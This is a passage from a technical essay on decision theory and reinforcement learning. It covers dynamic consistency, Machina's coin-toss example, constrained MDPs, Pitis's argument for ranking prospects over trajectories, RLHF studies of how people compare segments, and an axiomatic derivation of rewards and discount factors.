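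A similar argument applies when the odds are unknown. In a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or green in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red, with a known chance of 1/3, than on black, with a chance anywhere from 0 to 2/3. But they would rather bet on "black or green", with a known chance of 2/3, than on "red or green". Suppose they learn before betting that the ball is not green. The chance of red is then between 1/3 and 1, depending on how many balls are black. Bradley and Stefánsson conclude that this information makes a bet on red more ambiguous, and that a sensible planner would take this into account from the start.

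Hill (2020) argues that the usual definition of dynamic consistency is mistaken, and that a better one removes the conflict with preferences that violate expected utility. He holds that someone who knows more information will arrive before they choose is in a different position from someone who has to choose now, so a ranking made for choosing now isn't a plan for choosing after the information arrives.

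This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it leaves open how to count a gamble's stages, just as the Kreps–Porteus model leaves open how long a period should be. A seller could raise the gamble's price by splitting or merging stages without changing any of the odds.

### Giving up consequentialism

In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, Machina (1989) kept reduction and dynamic consistency but rejected consequentialism. He argued that it is a mistake to apply an agent's original preferences to the remaining branches as if the rest of the tree had never existed. An agent whose preferences violate independence cares about how the branches combine, so a risk it has already faced can still affect what it wants.

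In the second tree, the agent reaches the choice after avoiding an 89% chance of getting nothing. Machina's agent still counts this risk, so it compares all of C with all of D. It takes the gamble, by 9.6 to 8.8, as planned. In the first tree, the earlier chance was an 89% chance of $1 million, so it compares A with B and takes the million, also as planned. It keeps Allais's preferences, never changes its mind, and is timing neutral.

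Machina argues that it isn't irrational to let what you had for lunch affect what you want for dinner, and he sees no reason to treat past risks differently. To ignore past risks is in effect to assume that preferences are separable across branches, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

In his best-known example, a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent between giving the treat to Abigail and giving it to Benjamin, but she prefers tossing a fair coin to simply picking one of them. This violates independence, which implies that a toss between two equally good outcomes is exactly as good as either.

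The mother tosses the coin and Abigail wins. Benjamin objects that his mother prefers a coin toss to giving Abigail the treat, so she should toss again. If she looks only at what can still happen, he is right, and she would have to toss again after every result and never hand over the treat. In Machina's example, she replies that Benjamin has already had his chance. Bradley and Stefánsson calculate that if she tosses again whenever Abigail wins the first toss, Benjamin's overall chance is 3/4 and Abigail's is 1/4, which makes the plan as a whole unfair.

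The order of events also matters to her. If she sees how the coin landed before she decides which side stands for which child, she can no longer use it to be fair. So she would rather avoid looking at the coin until she has assigned the sides. Bradley and Stefánsson regard this as a harmless result of caring about people's chances, and think that calling it irrational begs the question against fairness.

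A common objection is that Machina describes the outcomes too coarsely. "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Abigail gets the treat because her mother picked her". If we list them separately, the mother can prefer the first and still maximise expected utility, and she has no reason to toss again. Bradley and Stefánsson accept this description as an alternative. But the finer description builds the past into the outcomes, so it satisfies consequentialism formally but arguably not as intended. It also weakens the theorem, because redescribing outcomes, like adding feelings to them, can justify almost any choice.

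Others explain the mother's behaviour without appealing to past risk. Bradley and Stefánsson mention a suggestion by the philosopher Ittay Nissan-Rozen that once Abigail has won the toss, the treat is hers and Benjamin no longer has a claim to it. Even without such a claim, a mother who cheated would take away the fair chance she had given Benjamin. Bradley and Stefánsson test this with a third child, who could have the whole treat, while a toss between the other two would waste a few crumbs. They think that after the toss the mother should still honour the result, even though giving the treat to the third child would avoid the waste, because going back on it would destroy the benefit of having had a fair chance.

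This makes the example less useful as a defence of Allais's choices, because a gambler alone with a clerk has promised nothing to anyone. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that an agent that wants to avoid risk or regret can do so at the second stage of either tree, regardless of the earlier announcement. They therefore reject consequentialism for the mother but reduction for the gambler. The comparison with lunch doesn't settle the matter either, because lunch leaves you full, and it is less clear what lasting effect a past chance of winning nothing has.

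To follow its plan, Machina's agent also has to remember branches that it never entered. At the moment of choice, its history is the same in both trees, since the clerk has announced that the ticket is one of 1–11. The trees differ in the prize that tickets 12–100 would have paid, so someone who sees only what happened to the agent can't predict what it will do next. There is also no obvious point at which the agent may stop counting old risks.

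### Giving up dynamic consistency

The remaining option is to keep reduction and consequentialism and accept that preferences change along the way. Economists first studied such changes in settings without risk, as when an agent's [tastes or discount rates shift over time]. Lotito retells an example by Hammond in which someone is deciding whether to try an addictive drug. Their favourite plan is to try it and stop before it does harm, their second choice is never to start, and their last is to become an addict. But they know that once they have started, they will prefer to continue.

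A naive agent ignores this, starts intending to stop, and becomes an addict. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will want later, rules out any plan it would not carry out, and never starts. A resolute agent starts and then stops because that was the plan, even though it would now rather continue.

In the second Allais tree, the naive agent plans to take the gamble but then takes the $1 million, which can cost it money. Suppose it holds C, and a trader offers to replace C with D for a small fee. The agent accepts. If the ticket turns out to be one of 1–11, the trader offers to replace the gamble with $1 million for another small fee, and the agent accepts again. It has then paid two fees for the prize that C would have given it. If the ticket is one of 12–100, the agent gets nothing, as it would have under C, and has paid one fee. In both cases, it ends up with less money than if it had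 kept C. Gustafsson (2022) defends each axiom of expected utility theory with arguments of this type, known as money pumps.

A sophisticated agent avoids this trap because it foresees the second swap and refuses the first. It takes the million in both trees, like the agent that gave up reduction. The two agents differ if someone offers to bind them to the gamble in advance. The sophisticated agent still ranks plans by their final odds, so it would pay to turn a plan worth 8.8 into one worth 9.6. The agent that gave up reduction values the gamble at 7.7 and would decline. The sophisticated agent always does what it expected to do, but its preferences are still inconsistent in the sense that matters for the theorem.

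The resolute agent, which the philosopher Edward McClennen described in 1990, takes the gamble without anyone having to bind it. It acts just like Machina's agent, but Machina's agent still wants the gamble when the choice arrives, whereas the resolute agent would rather have the million and follows its plan anyway. A critic can ask why the agent should follow a plan when nothing it still cares about favors doing so. McClennen answers that an agent that can keep its resolutions does better, by the standards it had at the start, than one that must pay for constraints or give up its best plan. This answer is more convincing for the drug, where stopping also protects the agent's health, than for the lottery, where taking the gamble serves only an earlier ranking of odds.

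Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020) asked subjects to bet on a version of Ellsberg's urn both before and after receiving a signal. Most subjects who did not mind unknown odds satisfied both consequentialism (ignoring what can no longer happen) and dynamic consistency (following their earlier plan). Most of those who disliked unknown odds violated at least one, and they were more likely to satisfy consequentialism than dynamic consistency. These results describe behaviour, and some of the subjects who abandoned their plans might regard doing so as a mistake.

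### Constrained decision problems

Engineers and governments often have goals that violate independence for a reason unrelated to their attitude to risk. A constrained Markov decision process has several reward functions, and the agent maximises the expected total of one subject to limits on the expected totals of the others. In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), Csaba Szepesvári gives the example of a government deciding how to limit the spread of a virus, and says that the problems we want to solve are often easiest to specify with several objectives.

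Bowling and colleagues use a small example in which an agent goes left or right twice.

| History | Main reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 1 | −1 |
| Left, right | 0 | −1 |
| Right, left | 1 | −1 |
| Right, right | 0 | 1 |

The agent wants as much of the main reward as possible, provided that the expected second reward is at least 0. It prefers any lottery that meets this condition to any that doesn't. An even chance of "right, left" and "right, right" meets the condition, with an expected second reward of 0 and an expected main reward of 0.5. "Left, left" for certain doesn't meet it, because its second reward is −1, so the agent prefers the even chance.

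Mixing each option in equal parts with "right, right" reverses the preference, which independence forbids. The mixture containing the even chance has an expected main reward of 0.25 and an expected second reward of 0.5. The mixture containing "left, left" has 0.5 and 0. Both are allowed, so the agent prefers the one with more of the main reward, which is now the "left, left" mixture. This happens because "right, right" adds enough of the second reward to make the "left, left" mixture allowed, while the even chance was already allowed without it.

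In this example, adding the two rewards together does not make an agent prefer the best allowed policy, whatever weight the second reward gets. That policy randomises, with an even chance of ending at "right, right" or at one of the histories that yield 1. An agent that maximises the weighted sum never chooses "right, right" if the weight is below ½ and always chooses it if the weight is above ½. At exactly ½, it is indifferent among all the mixtures, including those that break the limit.

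Since some people reject independence anyway, Bowling and colleagues also propose a weaker axiom, sequential consistency. Let h be a history that might occur, A and B two lotteries over what follows it, and C a lottery that gives h some chance of occurring. Write h·A for the history h followed by A, and C[h → A] for the lottery C changed so that A follows whenever h occurs. The axiom requires that

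h·A ≻ h·B if and only if C[h → A] ≻ C[h → B].

Under this axiom, the best way to continue after h is the same whether h is certain or only possible. What the agent wants next can depend on the events in h, but not on what might have happened instead. Independence implies this axiom, and Bowling and colleagues think the axiom is much harder to reject.

Constrained problems violate it too. Suppose the agent is certain to go right first. It can then choose left or right with equal chances, which gives a main reward of 0.5 and meets the limit exactly. This is better than going right again, which gives 0. Now suppose the agent has an even chance of going left twice and otherwise goes right first. The "left, left" branch contributes −0.5 to the expected second reward, so the agent must go right again on the other branch to bring the total back to 0. So its best step after going right depends on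 what it would have done if it had gone left.

Machina's mother violates sequential consistency in the same way. If Abigail had been certain to win the first toss, it would have been a sham, and a second toss would be fairer. But Abigail had only an even chance, so her mother should give her the treat.

Whether the violation is acceptable in a constrained problem depends on what the expected value represents. Suppose a thousand taxis follow the same policy, and the second reward measures their effect on a city's air. About half of them go left twice and pollute, so it makes sense for the others to compensate. But if there is only one taxi and it went right, it gives up part of its main reward to offset pollution that never happened. The fleet's owner could avoid the conflict by treating the history of all thousand taxis as a single outcome and ranking lotteries over such outcomes by expected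 utility, but the owner of one taxi has no such larger outcome to use.

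## Why might trajectories be the wrong things to compare?

Machina's mother cares about the child who could have won the toss, and the owner of a single taxi may care about pollution that the taxi never caused. A trajectory omits both, because it lists only what happened. Pitis argues, for a related reason, that a theory of preference should rank prospects rather than start from trajectories.

### A lucky drive along a cliff

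Suppose a driver can reach a town by a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The inland road is safe and worth 8. The cliff road is worth 9 if dry, but there is a 10% chance of ice. On ice, a driver who steers gently arrives late, which is worth 4, and a driver who brakes hard goes over the edge, which is worth −100.

Yesterday one car took the cliff road, which was dry, and another took the inland road. Both arrived. The cliff drive had the better outcome, by 9 to 8, but whether it was a good decision depends on what the driver would have done on ice. The cliff road was a good choice for a driver who would have steered gently, with an expected value of 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.5, and a terrible one for a driver who would have braked hard, with an expected value of 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 100 = −1.9. The trajectory is the same in both cases because the driver met no ice.

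The quality of the decision also depends on the odds. If the chance of ice were only 0.5%, the two trajectories would not change, but the cliff road would be worth about 8.5 even to a driver who brakes, and the inland road would again be the worse choice.

Pitis states the problem in terms of asymmetry, which requires that an agent that strictly prefers A to B never also strictly prefers B to A. This is about the weakest requirement one can place on a preference. But a passenger might rank the cliff drive higher on Monday, because it was quicker, and the inland drive higher on Tuesday, because the other driver would have braked. The passenger has then preferred each trajectory to the other, although neither trajectory has changed.

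The passenger seems to have answered two different questions without contradicting anything, and Pitis claims only that asymmetry can fail without further assumptions. If the passenger settles on one standard, asymmetry holds again. But outcomes are a much easier standard to settle on than decisions, because the passenger can judge outcomes from the trajectory alone. To judge decisions, the passenger also needs to know the odds of ice and the driver's habits. We could add these to the description of each state, but a description that covers everything the driver would do and how likely each result is would nearly be a prospect.

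Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, also questions independence, because people often consider what else could have happened when they judge a trajectory. Suppose the passenger values a safe arrival by the cliff road less when the alternative was a crash than when the alternative was being late. The value of the arrival then depends on which other trajectories are in the lottery, and independence rules this out.

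### Policies without a starting state

A policy includes what the driver would do on ice, which is one of the things a trajectory lacks. However, the policy doesn't include where the agent is.

The two disconnected sets of states in Pitis's example are like two road networks with no road between them. Cars keep left in the first and right in the second. "Always keep left" is the better policy in the first network and "always keep right" is better in the second, so an agent can't rank the two policies without knowing which network it is in.

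Averaging over the possible starting points gives an agent a preference between policies, but that preference can change with its beliefs about where it is. An agent with a 70% chance of starting in the first network may prefer "always keep left" beforehand, but if it then finds itself in the second network, it prefers "always keep right".

An agent that only wants the best policy can avoid this problem. The policy "keep left in the first network and right in the second" is at least as good as either alternative, wherever the agent starts. The difficulty is in ranking imperfect policies, which someone has to do when comparing two half-trained robots.

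### Prospects and internal states

A prospect specifies both the starting state and the policy, so the passenger in the driving example no longer has to guess where the drive begins or how the driver would behave. Three prospects start at the fork: take the cliff road and steer gently on ice, worth 8.5; take the inland road, worth 8; and take the cliff road and brake on ice, worth −1.9.

In his 2023 paper, Pitis defines a prospect as the random process that a state and a policy produce, whereas he previously defined it as the state-policy pair itself. Two policies that differ only in situations the agent can never reach now give the same prospect by definition, so he no longer needs a separate axiom to make the agent indifferent between them.

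A prospect still leaves out the past. Two drivers at the fork may both steer gently on ice, but one slid on ice this morning and now prefers the inland road, while the other had a quiet morning and prefers the cliff road. A single person who had these two experiences and preferences on different days would violate Markov preference, the assumption that the ranking of prospects does not depend on the date or the history.

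Pitis gives several reasons for accepting this assumption. If we ask only what the agent wants at the first date, there is no past to consider. Preferences that come from the standard ways of adding up rewards in a Markov decision process satisfy the assumption automatically. Designers also build it into many software agents, such as DQN, which learned to play Atari games. These reasons would not persuade a driver who thinks this morning's skid is a good reason to go inland.

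His remaining argument is more useful, because it shows how to put the past into the state. He starts from historical prospects, which pair a history with the policy that follows it, and thinks that few people will doubt asymmetry for these. He then calls two histories y and y′ equivalent if they end in the same state and, for all policies Π and Ω,

(y, Π) ≻ (y, Ω) if and only if (y′, Π) ≻ (y′, Ω).

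Each set of equivalent histories becomes one internal state. The fork becomes two internal states, "at the fork after a skid" and "at the fork after a quiet morning". What the driver had for breakfast doesn't affect the ranking, so it doesn't add another state. Preferences over policies now depend only on the internal state. Pitis compares this to DRQN, a version of DQN with a recurrent connection that carries information forward from earlier steps.

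This can require infinitely many states, even if the map has only a few places on it. If a driver becomes a little more cautious after each skid, for example, every number of skids needs its own internal state. Equivalent histories must also stay equivalent after the same further events, or the internal state won't be enough to work out what the agent will want next. Haskell's grouping of histories requires this explicitly. Pitis's definition doesn't, but the requirement follows from it for any agent that sticks to its plans on every branch.

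The definition also compares only policies that follow the same history, so we can't use it to judge whether it is better to be at the fork after a skid or after a quiet morning.

### What people judge when they compare segments

If Pitis is right, people who compare trajectories should be unsure what to judge, or should rely on things that the trajectories do not contain. Some evidence on this comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In a common form of RLHF, researchers ask people to compare segments, which are short stretches of a trajectory, and a program then looks for a reward function that would explain the answers.

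The program needs a model of how people choose. Most researchers have assumed that people compare partial returns, meaning the sums of the rewards within each segment. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people compare regret instead. Let V*(s) be the best expected return available from state s, and Q*(s, a) the expected return from taking action a in s and acting optimally afterwards. The regret of a segment is

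Σ [V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ)],

which adds up how much each action falls short of the best one. In both models, the larger the difference between two segments, the more likely a person is to pick the better one.

Knox and colleagues give a small example of how the models can conflict. An agent can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble with even odds of a win and a loss of 10.

| Segment | Partial return | Regret if a win pays 11 | Regret if a win pays 9 |
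|---|---|---|---|
| Safe option | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Gamble and win | 11 or 9 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Gamble and lose | −10 | 0 | 0.5 |

Partial return ranks winning above the safe option and losing below it, whether a win pays 11 or 9, so these rankings can't show whether the gamble is worth taking. Regret can, because the gamble has lower regret than the safe option when a win pays 11 and higher regret when it pays 9. But a person who judged only by regret would be indifferent between winning 11 and losing 10, because both result from the same decision. That may be a fair way to grade a decision, but few people would accept it as an account of what they want.

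To find out which model fits real choices, Knox and colleagues recruited 143 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Subjects learned to drive a delivery van around a grid of 100 cells. They lost 1 or 2 units for each move, depending on the road surface, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and gained 50 for reaching the destination. They then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments, most of them three moves long. Knox and colleagues removed 58 people who did badly on a comprehension test and 35 who preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. The other 50 gave 1,812 answers about 1,245 different pairs.

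The table shows how well each model predicted these answers. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to a subject's answer, so lower is better. The last column converts the loss back into a typical probability.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
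| Fitted mixture | 0.548 | 58% |

Regret predicts better than partial return, though neither predicts individual answers well. Knox and colleagues chose some of the pairs to help a program that learns with the partial return model, so the comparison is not biased against that model.

However, this experiment doesn't test whether people judge luck or decisions. The van's moves never had random results. In such a setting, most of the terms in the regret formula cancel, and what remains is

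V*(start) − (partial return + V*(end)).

The two models then differ only in whether people consider where a segment starts and ends. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) gives an example in which two segments both have a partial return of −2, but one has a regret of 4. This happens if each step has a reward of −1 and one segment takes two steps towards the goal while the other takes two steps away from it. Most people would prefer the segment that moves towards the goal, and they needn't think about luck to do so.

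When Knox and colleagues fitted the mixture's weights to the data, the value of the end state counted for 0.94 times as much as the rewards along the way, and the value of the start state for 0.53 times as much. The regret model would weight all three equally, and the partial return model would give the two states no weight. So the subjects did consider what the van could achieve after the end of the segment.

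*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) added chance to the grid. A van that entered one tunnel came out of another at random, which was a good gamble far from the destination but a bad one close to it. One group of ten people answered "Which path do you prefer?" A second group answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which was meant to make them judge by regret. A third answered "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which was meant to make them judge by the segment's rewards and the value of its end state.

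Neither special question moved answers significantly towards its intended standard. The third question had the unplanned effect of moving them significantly towards the other standard, regret. With ten people per group, this is weak evidence about any particular wording, and it doesn't show which standard people follow without prompting.

Other experiments by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, on a grid with no randomness, had clearer results. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved answers towards partial return. Showing people each segment's partial return or its regret, with about 40 people per group, moved answers towards whichever number they saw, although nobody told them to use it. Teaching people to calculate one of the two numbers also moved their answers towards it. But in a new game, only those who had learned partial return still used it, perhaps because regret is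 tiring to calculate.

In one experiment, all the groups learned the same rewards, so the interventions changed how people used those rewards to make comparisons. This supports Pitis's claim that asking people to compare trajectories doesn't by itself tell them which standard to use. It also supports the reply to him, because people can follow a standard once they have one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest deliberately collecting judgements of both outcomes and decisions. For example, someone can judge that winning a lottery is a better outcome than losing it, but that buying the ticket was a mistake.

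### Beliefs about the rest of the journey

When people value the end of a segment, they have to imagine what happens next, and they may be wrong. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, give the example of a robot looking for treasure on a grid. One segment takes a single step to the left edge, and another takes two steps towards the treasure. Someone who thinks the left edge is a dead end prefers the second segment, but someone who thinks the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right next to the treasure, prefers the first. Both want the robot to reach the treasure. If the grid doesn't wrap around and a program assumes that both people know this, it will wrongly conclude that the person who chose the first segment likes the left edge.

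Marklund and Van Roy propose that people compare bootstrapped returns, which add the person's own estimate of the value of the end state to the rewards within the segment:

r(s₀, a₀) + … + r(s_T₋₁, a_T₋₁) + V(s_T).

The estimate V may be wrong. The main theorem assumes that some reward function r represents the person's preferences over lotteries of infinite trajectories. It also assumes that the person prefers one segment to another exactly when they prefer the lottery that begins with that segment and continues in the way they imagine. Finally, the long-run behaviour of the imagined future must be the same whichever state it starts from.

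Under these assumptions, some pair of functions r and V explains all the person's comparisons of segments. In any such pair, r also represents the person's preferences over the lotteries. Mistaken beliefs affect V, but they change r only by a constant, which does not affect the ranking. A program that fits both functions can therefore separate what someone wants from what they believe.

Marklund and Van Roy tested this with two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 5 × 5 grid. One wrongly believed that the grid wrapped around. The program recovered the same reward function from both, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the range of rewards. It learned faster when both segments in a pair ended in the same state, because V then cancels out. The result shows what a program could learn from people who choose this way, but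 the test had no human subjects, so it doesn't show that real people do.

The second assumption gives Pitis part of what he wants. A segment followed by an imagined continuation is very close to a historical prospect, except that the person has to imagine the policy and the odds. But the assumption covers only risks that still lie ahead. Both drives in the cliff example end in the town, so V cancels out and the cliff drive scores higher, 9 to 8, no matter what the driver would have done on ice.

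A person's view of the agent's skill can also matter. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, also use the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The regret model assumes that the car will act optimally after each decision. In the ice example, that means steering gently, so the cliff road scores 0.5 higher. Dandekar and colleagues replace the optimal policy with the policy that the person expects the agent to follow. Someone who expects the car to brake on ice then rates the inland road 9.9 higher.

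They tested this idea on 259 people, of whom 146 passed the attention checks. One group watched a video of a simulated car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, but in each pair one car drove faster and had less room for error. The analysis used 46 people per group and only the answers that participants were extremely confident about. People who had seen the car crash favoured the cautious clips more than people who had seen it drive well (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and the group that had seen no video did not differ significantly from either of the other groups.

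A video of a crash might just make people think about danger, whatever they believe about this car. Dandekar and colleagues partly address this by asking participants which skills the car still needed to learn. Those who had seen it crash gave answers that were more critical of its safety. The instructions also told everyone that their answers would help improve a self-driving car, which encouraged them to think about its future behaviour. Someone asked only to rate two clips might think about it less.

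In a separate simulation, Dandekar and colleagues measured how much raters' wrong beliefs about an agent's skill can reduce its return. The agent moved around a small grid with cliffs and made some of its moves at random, and simulated raters made assumptions about how often. When the agent made no random moves, raters who knew this trained it to an average return of 7.92, compared with 3.47 for raters who thought half its moves were random. When half its moves were random, raters who knew this achieved −7.36, compared with −8.45 for raters who assumed none were. But correct beliefs weren't always best. When 10% of moves were random, raters who assumed none were achieved 3.11, compared with 1.47 for raters who assumed the true rate.

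These studies suggest that people who compare segments often assume a policy and a future they were not shown. That is a good reason not to treat their answers as preferences over the trajectories alone. The studies are weaker evidence for Pitis's original point about risks that are already over, because only the tunnel experiment separated good decisions from good luck, and it was very small.

### Comparing prospects that nobody chooses between

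Prospects are also problematic, because a full ranking of them includes comparisons that no agent ever faces, such as whether it is better to be at the fork or on the ice.

Pitis needs these extra comparisons to get a single utility scale. If the agent ranked policies separately in each state, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem would give every state its own scale, with its own zero and unit. We could then say that steering is better than braking on ice, but not how bad it is to be on ice.

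Ordinary choices reveal some of this information. A driver who takes the cliff road accepts a 10% chance of ending up on ice, which shows something about how bad they think ice is compared with a dry road. But no choice in either of the two separate road networks can lead to the other, so nothing the agent does could show which network it would rather be in.

Pitis answers with a version of the veil of ignorance, a thought experiment that the economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls used to compare societies. People behind the veil choose a society without knowing who they will be in it. Similarly, Pitis's agent chooses between lotteries over prospects from a hypothetical position outside all of them. He adds that for a machine this position is partly real. A designer can set the machine's internal state, including its beliefs about its own history, to anything, and may not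 be sure which hardware states correspond to which histories. But the designer can't choose the state of the outside world.

This works best when the preferences are the designer's, as Pitis assumes. A designer may have good reasons to start a delivery robot in a cautious internal state. It is less clear what the comparison means for a person, who has no designer and can't choose their past. Pitis could reply that the alternatives are no better, since ranking arbitrary lotteries over sequences of outcomes also involves comparing things that no agent is ever offered. He considers the veil slightly less hypothetical than those comparisons.

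It is harder to answer the practical objection that we can show someone two video clips and ask which they prefer, but we can't show them two prospects. A prospect includes what the agent would do in every situation it might reach, and the odds of reaching each one. On a grid of 100 cells with four moves in each, there are 4¹⁰⁰ deterministic stationary policies, or about 10⁶⁰. Researchers have asked people to compare single actions, whole policies, complete trajectories and segments. Pitis argues that none of these satisfies asymmetry without further assumptions, which researchers don't always state. But he admits he has no obvious way to ask people about prospects instead.

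One partial remedy is to give raters more of the prospect before they answer. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing them an unselected sample of the current agent's behaviour. A rater who has seen the car brake on ice several times no longer has to guess what it would have done on the cliff road. But the sample would have to include driving on ice, and a short sample is likely to miss the rare situations that matter most.

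In the 2023 paper, Pitis proposes keeping preferences over trajectories but deriving them from preferences over prospects, by working out the rewards that those preferences imply and adding them up along each trajectory. If the values in the driving example are such rewards, the lucky cliff drive scores 9 and the inland drive 8, even for a driver who would have braked on ice. So his method also ranks trajectories by their outcomes. The fault in the driver's decision appears only in the ranking of prospects, where that driver's plan to take the cliff road is worth −1.9. Someone who starts from lotteries over trajectories can draw the same distinction, since the braking driver's lottery includes the crash.

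## What utility function follows from preferences over states and policies?

If an agent's preferences over lotteries of prospects satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, some function U(s, Π) gives the utility of each prospect, which consists of a starting state s and a policy Π. But those axioms don't connect the utility of a prospect that starts today with the utilities of the prospects the agent may face tomorrow. Pitis adds three axioms that do, and derives from them a reward and a discount factor for each action in each state.

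The main example is an agent that walks forever along the side of a cliff, on one of three parallel paths at different heights. At each step the agent can stay on its path or jump down to the next one, but it can't climb back up.

| Start | Plan | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Low path | Stay forever | 100 |
| Middle path | Stay forever | 0 |
| Middle path | Jump down now | 80 |
| Middle path | Stay one step, then jump down | 70 |
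| High path | Stay forever | 50 |
| High path | Jump down twice in a row | 70 |
| High path | Stay one step, then jump down twice | 60 |

These preferences don't look irrational. The agent likes the low path best and wants to get there soon. If the agent will never get there, it prefers the high path to the middle one.

### Three axioms for planning

The first addition is the irrelevance of unrealizable actions. Write P(s, Π) for the random process of states and actions that policy Π produces from state s. Then

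if P(s, Π) = P(s, Ω), then (s, Π) ~ (s, Ω).

In other words, plans for situations the agent can't reach don't affect its preferences. This lets us write aΠ for the policy of taking action a now and following Π afterwards, without specifying what the agent would have done first in another state.

The dynamic consistency axiom compares preferences just before and just after an action. Let T(s, a) be the lottery over next states that results from taking action a in state s. The axiom requires that

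(s, aΠ) ≻ (s, aΩ) if and only if (T(s, a), Π) ≻ (T(s, a), Ω).

So the agent ranks two ways of continuing in the same order just before and just after it takes the action.

"Just after" means before chance determines where the action leads. Suppose a loose stone gives the agent an even chance of sliding from the high path to the middle one on its next step. Under policy Π, it stays on the high path forever if it keeps its footing, and jumps to the low path if it slides. Under policy Ω, it jumps down twice if it keeps its footing, and stays on the middle path forever if it slides. Π is worth ½ × 50 + ½ × 80 = 65, and Ω is worth ½ × 70 + ½ × 0 = 35. The agent prefers Π both before and just after it steps on the stone. If it then finds that it has kept its footing, it prefers Ω, by 70 to 50, but this doesn't violate the axiom.

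Haskell instead requires the agent's current preferences to match those it will have once the next state is known. Pitis doesn't need this requirement because independence has the same effect. If two policies differ only in what the agent does after a slide, they are identical when it doesn't slide. By independence, the agent then ranks them the same way before the step as it would after sliding.

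The last axiom, horizon continuity, concerns the distant future. Let ΠₙΩ be the policy of following Π for n steps and Ω from then on. The axiom requires that

U(s, ΠₙΩ) → U(s, Π) as n → ∞.

The agent's actions after step n must matter less as n grows. Staying on the high path for 0, 1, 2 or 3 steps before jumping down twice has utility 70, 60, 55 or 52.5 respectively, and these values approach 50, the utility of staying forever. An agent that assigned utility 70 to reaching the low path, however late, and 50 to never reaching it would violate the axiom. Pitis's axioms therefore exclude some goals of the form "get there eventually", even though such a goal is not obviously irrational.

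### From the axioms to a recursion

For a fixed state s and action a, we can assign a number to each continuation policy Π in two ways. We can use U(s, aΠ), the utility of the whole plan just before the action, or E[U(s′, Π)], the expected utility of the continuation just after the action, where s′ is drawn from T(s, a).

By dynamic consistency, the two functions rank all continuations in the same order. At a similar point in their derivation, Kreps and Porteus could conclude only that one function was an increasing function of the other. Pitis can conclude more because his policies can be random. An agent can mix two continuations by tossing a coin to decide which to follow. Pitis treats this mixture as a lottery over prospects, which assumes that the agent is indifferent to when the coin is tossed. Both functions then assign a mixture the average of the values of its parts.

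The two functions are therefore von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities for the same preferences over the same mixtures, so one must be a positive affine transformation of the other. Call the constant that it adds R and the positive number that it multiplies by Γ. Both can depend on the state and the action we fixed, so

U(s, aΠ) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) E[U(s′, Π)].

This is the affine recursion. R acts as a reward and Γ as a discount factor, but neither was assumed at the start.

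We can use the table to calculate both constants for the action of staying on the middle path. After one step, jumping down is worth 80 and staying forever is worth 0. Before that step, the plan to stay once and then jump down is worth 70, and the plan to stay forever is worth 0. So Γ = (70 − 0)/(80 − 0) = 0.875 and R = 0 − 0.875 × 0 = 0.

These two continuations also determine the value of any other. For example, staying for a second step and then jumping is worth 70 after the first step, which is 7/8 of the way from 0 to 80. The agent therefore finds it as good as a 7/8 chance of jumping at once and a 1/8 chance of staying forever. By dynamic consistency, the agent must also find them equally good before the first step, when the mixture is worth 7/8 × 70 + 1/8 × 0 = 61.25. The recursion gives the same value, 0 + 0.875 × 70.

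For staying on the high path, the same calculation gives Γ = (60 − 50)/(70 − 50) = 0.5 and R = 50 − 0.5 × 50 = 25.

This argument depends on random policies. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) applies the axioms only to lotteries over deterministic plans, with the plan drawn before the agent starts to act. The recursion then holds for deterministic continuations, but the axioms don't determine the value of random ones without a further assumption.

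If we apply the recursion to its own right-hand side again and again, we get

U(s, Π) = E[R₀ + Γ₀R₁ + Γ₀Γ₁R₂ + …],

where Rₜ and Γₜ are the reward and discount factor of the action taken at step t. This is a discounted return with a product of varying factors in place of a power of γ. The recursion itself doesn't need horizon continuity, but the infinite sum does, since the axiom makes the remainder vanish.

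Horizon continuity also helps to show that if some policy is optimal from every state, then some stationary policy is optimal too. Suppose the agent takes the first step of the original policy and then restarts it. The agent does at least as well as before, because the policy is optimal from whatever state it reaches. It can restart after every step, any number of times. In the limit, it always acts as the original policy would on its first step, so it follows a stationary policy that is also optimal.

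Preferences determine the discount factors but not the rewards. If we rescale the utilities to U′ = kU + m, each Γ stays the same, while each reward becomes kR + m(1 − Γ). Adding 100 to every utility in the cliff example raises the reward for staying on the middle path from 0 to 12.5, and for staying on the high path from 25 to 75. Every reward would rise by the same amount if there were a single discount factor, but when discount factors vary, we can't conclude from an action's reward alone that the action is attractive.

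### Why one discount factor is not enough

In an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP) with a fixed discount factor γ, an agent that receives R at every step forever gets R/(1 − γ). The value of staying one step and then following a plan worth V is therefore

R + γV = (1 − γ) × (value of staying forever) + γV.

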